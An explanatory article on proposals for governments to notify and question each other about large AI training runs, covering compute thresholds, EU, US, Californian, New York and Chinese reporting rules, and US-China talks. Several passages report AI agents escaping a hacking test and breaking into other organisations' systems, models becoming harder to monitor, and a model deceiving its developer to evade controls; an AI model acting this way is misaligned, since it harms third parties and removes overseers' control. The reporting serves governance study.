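# Self-reporting and peer review of frontier AI training runs

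## What are self-reporting and peer review of training runs?

Self-reporting and peer review of training runs is a proposed way for governments to keep track of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) projects. AI companies would tell their own government about very large training runs. Governments would then notify one another of these runs, and each could send the others written questions about what they had reported or left out. The idea has not been put into practice for AI. Its parts come from older agreements, above all those of the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members must notify one another of their subsidies and many other trade measures and may question each other about them.

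### Training runs and their size

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or substantially changes it. The model behind a chatbot consists of billions of numbers, which start with random values. For weeks or months, thousands of specialised chips run the model on examples, measure the error in its predictions and adjust the numbers to reduce it. Developers usually follow this first phase with others, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards successful attempts.

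People usually measure a training run's size by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, that its chips perform. The total is the number of chips times the operations each one actually performs per second times the length of the run in seconds. For example, 20,000 chips that could each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, but average 40% of that, would perform about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

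Governments already use such totals to set compute thresholds, which are numbers of FLOP above which some duty applies. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) give two examples in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. The European Union's AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as carrying systemic risk. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The run in the example would have exceeded the first threshold but not the second. Researchers disagree about whether to count only the first phase of training or the later phases too (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025).

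A government would care about this number because more training compute has tended to produce more capable models, which can do more damage. That pattern may not always hold, so a threshold works only as a first filter for finding runs that deserve a closer look. Compute also has practical advantages over data and algorithms as a target for monitoring. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, points out that large runs need big physical installations, that only a few companies can afford them, and that a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. However, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) observes that a regulator who knows the location and owner of a large cluster still knows little about what the owner does with it. A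 report of the run itself would provide that information.

### Two layers and five parts

In the first layer, developers report to their government. In one version described by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a developer gives notice before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider (the company that rents out the chips) checks that notice before granting access. Providers can also file their own reports. Executive Order 14110 required American providers to identify foreign customers who used their services to train a frontier model (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud*).

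In the second layer, governments report to each other. A government can report only what it knows, so any gap in its domestic reporting law also limits what its peers learn. If a report is missing, the government may be concealing a run, or the company may never have told the government about it.

The second layer has five parts, which come into play in this order:

1. **Notification.** A party (a state that has joined the agreement) formally states that a run above the compute threshold is planned, under way or finished.
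2. **Nil return.** A party with no such run in the period formally states that too. Otherwise an empty file might mean that nothing happened, that nobody checked, or that somebody forgot.
3. **Written question.** Another party asks, on the record, about a notification or about a silence.
4. **Response deadline.** The answer falls due on a fixed date, after which the lack of one counts as a failure to answer.
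5. **Public record.** A secretariat, the agreement's permanent staff, publishes the names of parties that have not filed or not replied.

Suppose a party files a nil return for the first half of the year, and in August a company on its territory releases a model that looks far too capable for a small run. A second party can ask how the company trained it. The first party may then correct its return, explain why the run fell below the threshold, or let the deadline pass and be named on the list. The procedure is peer review because the other parties do the examining, and no court or inspectorate above them issues a ruling.

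The Board's model includes only the first of these parts and a check by the compute provider. The case for the other four is based on how they have worked outside AI.

### What reporting leaves to verification

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. A report alone gives little such confidence because the reporting party controls everything in it, so verification tests the report against independent evidence.

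There are several ways to get that evidence. In an audit, outside examiners review a developer's documents or systems. In an inspection, foreign officials visit a data centre, check a random sample of the chips against the declared list, and perhaps leave cameras behind. Inspectors could also re-run part of a declared computation, in a facility that both sides trust, to see whether it gives the stated result. Hardware-based methods put the check in or beside the chip. For instance, a chip might prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers at known places, since the delay in its reply limits how far away it can be. Anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the answer, which is why Scher and Thiergart estimated that secure versions were at least two years away when they wrote. The expert estimates cited by the UN Scientific Advisory Board vary more widely, from two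 years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

Peer review requires no access to anyone's buildings or chips, which makes it attractive but also limits it. A party can base its questions on press reports, satellite images or its own intelligence, but it has no right to make inspections.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) splits verification into two tasks: checking that declared uses of large-scale compute are what their owners claim, and making sure that there are no undeclared uses. Self-reporting supplies the declarations needed for the first task but does very little for the second. The Board says plainly that self-reporting cannot replace external oversight. It also expects that any gradual approach would have to start with simpler techniques, including self-reporting, because the hardware will take years.

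### What advocates hope to gain

Robert Trager, director of the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argued at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 for an international reporting regime covering both developers and compute providers. According to the initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024), his main reason was that a developer could evade scrutiny at home by splitting a run between providers and across borders. Suppose three countries each regulate runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer divides a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP equally among them. Each government sees only 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and has no reason to act. Only someone with all three figures can tell that the run exceeds the threshold. The concern is reasonable because Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let distant data centres work as one.

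This argument holds only if the reporting duty covers the whole training run, wherever the chips are, or if providers must report at a lower threshold than the one that triggers regulation. If each of the three providers reports only what exceeds 10²⁶ on its own premises, none of them reports anything, and there are no figures to add up. A developer trying to evade the rules will not volunteer the total, so the providers' reports are more useful here than the developer's.

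Trager acknowledged that providers owe their customers confidentiality, which he would protect by reporting only metadata where possible and by using privacy-preserving techniques. He also acknowledged that states have secrets, which may call for national security exceptions. These exceptions would weaken reporting more, because one wide enough to cover military work would leave out the training runs that rival governments worry about most.

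Another purpose of self-reporting and peer review is to stop governments from misjudging each other. A government that does not know what its rival is training may assume the worst and speed up its own programme. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests that more transparency about AI capacities could lower the risk of escalation or an arms race. That is plausible, but reports will reassure only governments that believe them, and an honest report of an unexpectedly large run could just as easily cause alarm. Governments may also be reluctant to report. Sastry and colleagues warn that information about compute use would be commercially and strategically sensitive.

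Advocates also want data on which to base later limits. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would start regulating at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range, and the people who made them expect to revise the figure as better algorithms get more out of the same compute. Negotiators could learn from a few years of notifications how many runs each figure would cover and in which countries. The reporting threshold has to be lower than any limit the parties might later want to discuss, because there will be no record of runs below it.

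### Why would anyone report a run they want to hide?

The obvious objection to self-reporting and peer review is that a reporting form will not stop a state that might spend billions of dollars on breaking an agreement in secret. Scher and Thiergart design their mechanisms against such states.

Under a voluntary scheme, a state that wants to hide a training run can stay silent without breaking a promise, because it never agreed to report. Under a binding duty with nil returns, which states must file even when they have no runs to report, it has to either file nothing or file a false statement. Filing nothing is already a breach, and the secretariat lists the state as missing. If the state files a false statement and a former employee later talks, or somebody finds the data centre, the other parties can compare the evidence with a dated document. They do not have to argue about what the state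 intended or whether it had agreed to disclose anything.

I think the reply is sound, but it proves less than one might like. The reporting duty makes deceit riskier, but evidence of deceit still has to come from outside the reporting system and may come too late to matter. A government can also file a false nil return in good faith because a company withheld information from it, so a false return doesn't always show that the government lied.

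How useful that is depends on how strongly parties want to deceive. Scher and Thiergart consider an agreement that forbids large runs, under which a party could gain a great deal by cheating. A regime that only collects information lets a party continue any run it reports. Reporting still means giving up some secrecy, so parties would have some reason to conceal runs, but it should be a weaker one. Carelessness and neglect may then be more common problems, which deadlines and published lists can at least expose.

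### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No international agreement appears to require any state to tell another about a training run. Scholefield and colleagues surveyed the field in early 2025 and found that many existing initiatives relied on voluntary commitments or broad principles. Some draft treaties have stricter terms, but governments have not adopted them.

The most important talks for this question are between the United States and China. In May 2026 Beijing confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). They had held a first round by 24 September (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). A day later the White House announced a standing "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI.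 In closely matching statements, both governments said they would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

None of this amounts to notice of training runs. An incident report comes after something has gone wrong, whereas a notification would be routine and might concern a run that never causes trouble.

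Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details of their content or timing, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). It is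 unclear whether officials held the promised November exchange as a separate session. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends limiting the US-China dialogue to a modest exchange of technical best practices, without negotiation, and advises against anything that resembles arms control. Binding notifications with deadlines for answers would go well beyond that. Trump has also stated his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA.

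The US administration has been working through an accord with AI companies. On 3 December, officials met the signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to set dates for milestones. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies are to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the year, and aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. It reports no milestone for giving notice of training runs.

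## What must AI developers already report, and do they?

Developers of the largest AI models must already report to several governments. Most of these reports are due when a developer releases a model or after something goes wrong. Of the rules in force, the European Union's come closest to requiring notice of a training run, because a developer must notify regulators once it knows that a model will pass a compute threshold. The United States drafted a rule in 2024 that would have come closer, but never put it into force.

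| Law | Event to report | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposed rule of 2024 (never in force) | Training run above 10²⁶ operations, or a very large computing cluster | Commerce Department | Fixed dates, four times a year | $10,000 or a year in prison |
| EU AI Act | Model that has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission | Two weeks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
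| EU AI Act | Serious incident | European Commission | Without undue delay | As above |
| California SB 53 | Release of a model above 10²⁶ operations | The public | On release | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | As above |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety incident | Office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
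| China's 2023 generative AI measures | Public launch of a service that could sway public opinion | Cyberspace Administration | Before launch | Suspension of the service |

### The American rule that never took effect

Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from companies developing, or planning to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and could pose a serious risk to security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. On 11 September it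 proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024).

A company would have had to notify BIS if it was conducting a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or planned one within six months. Anyone acquiring a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations a second would also have had to notify BIS. A cluster at that threshold would have about 100,000 chips of the kind in the earlier example, and at 40% of its peak it could finish a 10²⁶ run in 29 days. The training-run threshold was still necessary, because a developer with 20,000 of those chips could reach 10²⁶ operations in about five months without owning a reportable cluster.

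Notices would have been due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, each listing everything planned for the next six months. Because these periods overlap, a run planned well in advance would have appeared in two notices before it began, and BIS could have seen whether the plan had changed.

The notice would be only an email. BIS would then send questions about the planned training, who held the model's weights (its learned parameters) and how they guarded them, and the results of the company's tests for dangerous abilities. The company would have 30 calendar days to answer. If BIS found a notice or an answer incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it, and BIS could keep sending it back. The company would have seven days to answer follow-up questions, although it could ask for longer, and BIS set no deadline for itself.

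This schedule suited companies that plan far ahead. A company that decided on 16 April to start a 100-day run the following week would not have to tell BIS until 15 July. If BIS sent its questions that same day, the answers would be due on 14 August, about two weeks after the run had ended. The draft was also inconsistent about which activities to report. Its introduction described reports on activities during the quarter just finished, but the clause on timing mentioned only activities planned for the next six months.

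Under the rule, a company that had once notified BIS of a run or a cluster, but had nothing to report in a later quarter, would have to send an "affirmation of no applicable activities". After seven such quarters in a row, it could stop. A company that had never notified BIS of anything would not have to send one, so BIS could not have inferred anything from its silence.

BIS expected the reporting burden to be small. It estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time and that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or roughly 330 hours each if there were 15. Almost no model then in use had reached 10²⁶ operations, so the early notices would mostly have been about future runs.

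The Defense Production Act would have kept the answers confidential unless the president decided that withholding them was contrary to the national defence. That would have protected trade secrets but complicated any agreement to notify other governments. The US government would probably have needed a presidential decision or a new law to share even the size of a training run.

AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, listed the reporting rule as a proposal in November 2024. No final version appears to have followed, and two months later President Trump repealed the executive order that had called for the rule. The January 2024 survey therefore seems to be the only time the US government has required developers across the industry to describe their training plans. BIS did not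 state in its proposal how many companies had received the survey or answered on time, so the survey can't be used to judge how well the quarterly system would have worked.

Federal agencies can still demand information case by case. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each about past safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to The News' *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. A subpoena can demand far more detail than a quarterly email. But the FTC sent these after AI models had reportedly hacked websites, and an agency has no reason to request information about a training run it hasn't heard of.

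### The EU's two-week notice

Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* explains that a model is presumed to fall into the Act's systemic-risk class once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met".

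The second half of that sentence makes this resemble notice of a training run. The drafters reasoned in recital 112 of the Act that developers have to allocate computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. The earlier example run, with 20,000 chips working for 100 days, would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in its third week. Even a developer that waited until then would have to give notice by about day 29. A developer that counted from the day it settled its plan might have to give notice before training began.

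The duty is narrower than the one in the American draft, though. It arises once for each model, so developers do not have to file further reports on a schedule or confirm that they have nothing to report. It binds developers that place models on the EU market, so a laboratory in California or Beijing that trains a model purely for its own use, or for customers elsewhere, may not have to report to the EU.

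A developer can argue in its notification that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. This lets it act when a developer fails to notify it, provided that somebody has noticed the model. After such a decision, the developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must present new evidence.

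The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Article 52(6), which *Article 52 procedure* reproduces, sets no date for the first list and does not specify what it must contain. The Commission could comply by publishing only model names, without notification dates or compute figures, in which case readers could not tell which developers had notified late.

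These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, so until then it could not fine a developer that missed the two-week limit. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The highest fine for a developer with €20 billion in turnover would be €600 million.

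### What has Brussels asked, and what has it learned?

The AI Office, the Commission's unit for general-purpose models, acted quickly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates its first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so the earlier date seems more likely. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed this was the first use of the new powers.

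One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not joined the AI Office's informal talks about compliance, according to Mondaq. That is a large number a year after the duty began, but these companies are not necessarily in breach, because the Act gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

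Lawyers describe the legal force of these letters differently. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, and Article 101 of the Act allows fines for failing to comply with one. But Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, under a related part of the Act, companies may ignore a simple request and can be fined only for a false reply.

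The point has not yet mattered, because the companies have all answered the safety questions, as Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists on 9 November. She said her staff were analysing the answers, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. This is encouraging for a procedure that depends on written questions, but the developers faced a regulator with new powers to fine them, and governments questioning each other would have no comparable power. The Commission has not published the answers, so outsiders cannot judge how complete they were.

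Companies have done less well at reporting incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed incident reports, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But she said the Commission lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

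On 6 November the Commission therefore sent both companies more specific questions. According to DN, it asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. A well-designed incident form would have collected most of these basic facts the first time.

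Virkkunen explained the gaps by saying that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. The dates support this. The earliest of Anthropic's three break-ins was in April, but the company disclosed them only on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a week after the attack and four days after Hugging Face made it public.

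Legal deadlines do little about this kind of delay because they usually start when the developer becomes aware of the incident. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, developers have five days from that moment to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A developer could meet this deadline and still report a breach that happened three months earlier. Large training runs should be easier to report on time, because a developer can hardly claim it didn't know it was running 20,000 chips for months.

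It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Hardwareluxx reports that experts think it does not, because it generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. But according to Hardwareluxx's account of Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), a Commission official said the Act can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. The experts' reading would leave a serious gap, since some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models under test.

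By mid-October the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty, and it appears to have made no finding since. Virkkunen said that requests for information are the usual first step and that formal investigations could follow. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other campaign groups object that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They urge EU leaders to build the EU's capacity to check those claims, including claims about compute.

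### American states and China

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American state law written for the largest AI developers. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a report on each such model when they release it. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks they see in using their models internally. These summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer can propose a different schedule.

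Those summaries come closest to notification of training runs, because they can cover models the public has never seen. But developers do not have to announce that a run has started or how large it is. The state could learn about a new model from a summary, but only after the developer had begun to use it.

California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts when it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into another company's servers and hurts nobody might therefore fall outside the law. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish anonymised summaries of the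 incident reports until 2027, so there is no official count yet of how many developers have filed.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. They have had to register with the state since November 2026, according to WXXI News in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). The register solves a problem that BIS left open in its draft, because a regulator with a list of everyone who might have to report can tell which of them has not done so.

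China requires companies to report earlier in a product's life than the American states do, but still not at the training run. Under its interim measures of 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. By the end of March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration had recorded 346 such filings. The measures exempt research and internal use, so the government would not learn from filings about a model that a developer kept to itself. It may well know about large training runs through other channels, such as state funding or its ties with the companies.

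### What do developers disclose when nobody compels them?

Before these laws existed, governments relied mainly on promises. Sixteen companies made voluntary AI safety commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored each company on what it had publicly done, using a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. On the commitment to protect model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

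The scorers could count only public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security, so the zeros do not prove that 11 companies left their models unprotected. Public evidence is still the relevant measure for a reporting regime, because a promise does not reassure other governments if nobody can see whether it is kept.

The commitments that companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 were easier to check because each signatory was to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework would describe which risks the company considered intolerable and how it would respond to them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, counted 12 companies with such a policy, out of 20 signatories. This is better than one might expect from a promise without penalties, but eight missing companies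 out of 20 would be a serious gap in a notification system, especially if they were the ones that others most wanted to hear from.

Developers have also published some safety documents late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card (a short account of a model's abilities, tests and risks) about three weeks later. In August, *TIME* reported that 60 British lawmakers had accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise. Three weeks is a modest delay by the standards of international reporting, but a model card is most useful to outsiders when people first start using the model.

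The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a voluntary reporting scheme under the G7's Hiroshima Process. Organisations fill in a common questionnaire about how they manage AI risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round in 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but no Chinese developer. The questions cover policies and practices, so a company can answer every one without mentioning any particular training run.

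The broadest measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academics score developers on whether they disclose each of 100 pieces of information. In the 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues found that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall comes from changes to the indicators and the list of companies, so it overstates how much less any one developer discloses. Still, the scores show no sign that developers become more open as their models become more powerful.

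The index found that training compute was among the subjects developers were most secretive about. OpenAI withheld the figure for GPT-4 in March 2023, citing competition and safety, but in July 2024 Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. For most leading models, the public has had to rely on outside researchers' estimates, which are based on chip counts, training times and the finished model's performance.

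The European Commission is in a better position than the US government to get compute figures from developers. Developers of general-purpose models must state in their technical documentation how much compute they used, and the AI Office can ask to see it. European officials may therefore already be able to get the figures that a party to an international agreement would have to report, at least for models on the EU market. American officials lost their clearest way to get the same figures when the 2024 rule lapsed, even though most of the developers are American.

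## Which runs must be notified, when, and in what detail?

A notification rule needs a trigger that a developer can work out before training begins. American and European rules use training compute. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes compute as a very imperfect proxy for risk, further removed from actual harm than a model's abilities are, but relatively easy to measure. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that people often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it. But a developer does know beforehand how many chips it has reserved.

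### Estimating the size of a run

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which PPC Land (2025) reproduces, include two ways to estimate training compute. One is the earlier calculation from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. The other starts from the model itself:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

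A token is a word or part of a word. Running the model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is close to the figure of about 3.8 × 10²⁵ that Austria's regulator gives for the largest Llama 3.1 model, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

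The formula works for models that use all their parameters on every token, but many recent models use only a fraction of them. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the smaller parameter count, well under the EU threshold, and 6 × 10²⁵ with the larger one, well over it. Developers should therefore have to describe their method along with the result, as the Commission expects.

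The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% in compute estimates, since developers have to make them before they finish training. A developer could report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith for a run that ended up using 1.04 × 10²⁵. An agreement could cover such runs by requiring notice whenever the estimate plus 30% crosses the threshold. With a threshold of 10²⁵, developers would have to give notice of any run they estimate will use more than about 7.7 × 10²⁴.

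Governments also have to agree on which computation counts. The Commission's general rule is to include everything that contributes to the model's abilities. That covers initial training, later fine-tuning and the generation of private training data, including examples the developer discards. Developers can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of separate models that score the main model's answers. Governments could choose a different rule, but they all need to use the same one. Otherwise two honest parties could report different totals for the same run and have grounds to suspect each other.

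### Before the start, at the threshold or after the end

Large clusters can pass a threshold quickly. The 100,000-chip cluster described earlier, which could finish a 10²⁶ run in 29 days, would pass 10²⁵ in about three. If notice is due two weeks after the run crosses 10²⁵, the government may not hear of it until day 17. The developer would have finished the 3.6 × 10²⁵ run in the example about six days before that.

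| Chips | Time to pass 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice due two weeks later | Compute used by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 14.5 days | Day 29 | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | Day 17 | 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 1,000,000 | 7 hours | Day 15 | 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The Commission's guidelines deal with much of this problem. Developers should estimate the total before they start the first large phase, and if the estimate exceeds the threshold, the two weeks start then. But a developer that completes its estimate the day before training could still finish the example run before the notice was due. The guidelines are also not legally binding, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges.

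A fixed notice period before the run starts would be safer. A draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superhuman AI, includes one. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require governments to report those between 10²² and 10²⁴ to an international agency before they begin. A run could go ahead if the agency neither responded nor extended the period within 30 days.

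Thirty days' notice would also give other governments time to ask questions, although a transparency regime does not involve approving runs. Suppose a party gives notice 30 days before starting a 29-day run to 10²⁶ FLOP, another party sends a question two weeks later, and the answer is due 30 days after that. The answer would arrive about two weeks into training. If the first party instead gave notice on the day the run crossed 10²⁶ FLOP, the answer would arrive about six weeks after the run ended.

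Developers could probably give 30 days' notice of the first phase. Belfield describes a frontier run as expensive and preceded by a lot of planning and internal checks. Reinforcement learning is harder to schedule because a developer may extend it from week to week if the results are good. Notice within a few days of a decision to extend seems more realistic.

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) make the best argument against early notice in *AI Model Registries*. They want developers to register models shortly before public release. They argue that early in development, a developer cannot yet report the model's abilities or how much compute fine-tuning will use, and would have to file paperwork on many models that are never released.

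Those are good reasons to keep the first notice short, but not to drop it. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can cause harm before release, for instance if someone steals it or its developer loses control of it during testing. The OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins of 2026 both happened before release. McKernon and colleagues also think governments should eventually see models during development, once officials have the capacity to handle the reports.

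A completion report would add the actual compute, the dates and the results of safety tests. Between the first notice and this report, the developer would file an update only if something important changed. Reasonable triggers would be a shift of more than 30% in the compute estimate, a new site, a delay of more than a month or a cancellation. This would avoid the constant administrative pressure that McKernon and colleagues expect from quarterly reports. It would also stop a party from giving notice of a modest run and then letting it grow to ten times the size.

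### How a threshold goes wrong

Some researchers oppose any fixed compute threshold. Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), argues that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for one to work. This criticism applies more strongly to a threshold that triggers expensive safety duties than to one that triggers a two-page form. Setting the threshold for a form too low creates some unnecessary paperwork, while setting it too high could cause governments to miss dangerous models.

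*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that, as training becomes more efficient, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. A model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 10²⁴ in two years at the slowest rate and about 3 × 10²¹ at the fastest, which is less than the smallest run the draft treaty would cover. That range is too wide for an agreement to set a sensible schedule of future thresholds. The paper concludes that thresholds must come down, and that compute-based rules may stop working if people can eventually train dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters.

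In Europe, by contrast, the political pressure has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted this to ease the burden on local firms. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ in the coming months, and the Commission had not committed to a change.

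Both sides have a point because they want the threshold for different purposes. The EU's systemic-risk category is meant to cover models that match the most advanced ones, and that standard rises every year. A government worried about a fixed danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, needs a threshold that falls as training becomes more efficient. The lower figure makes more sense for notification, because a secretariat could handle tens or even hundreds of short forms a year and developers wouldn't have to run expensive tests merely because they had filed one.

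The figure will need regular revision wherever it starts. Under Article 51 of the AI Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu), the Commission must amend the threshold "when necessary" to keep up with the technology. It can do so without a new law, but it has no deadline. Parties to an agreement could put the figure in an annex and vote on it every year. The draft treaty would let officials at the international agency change it, which would be faster but would require governments to give up more control.

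**Later training.** Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the first phase and, six months later, another 4 × 10²⁴ on reinforcement learning. Neither phase alone crosses the EU threshold, but their total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ does. The Commission treats everything the same developer does to a model after the first large phase begins as part of the same model, so the duty to notify would arise during reinforcement learning.

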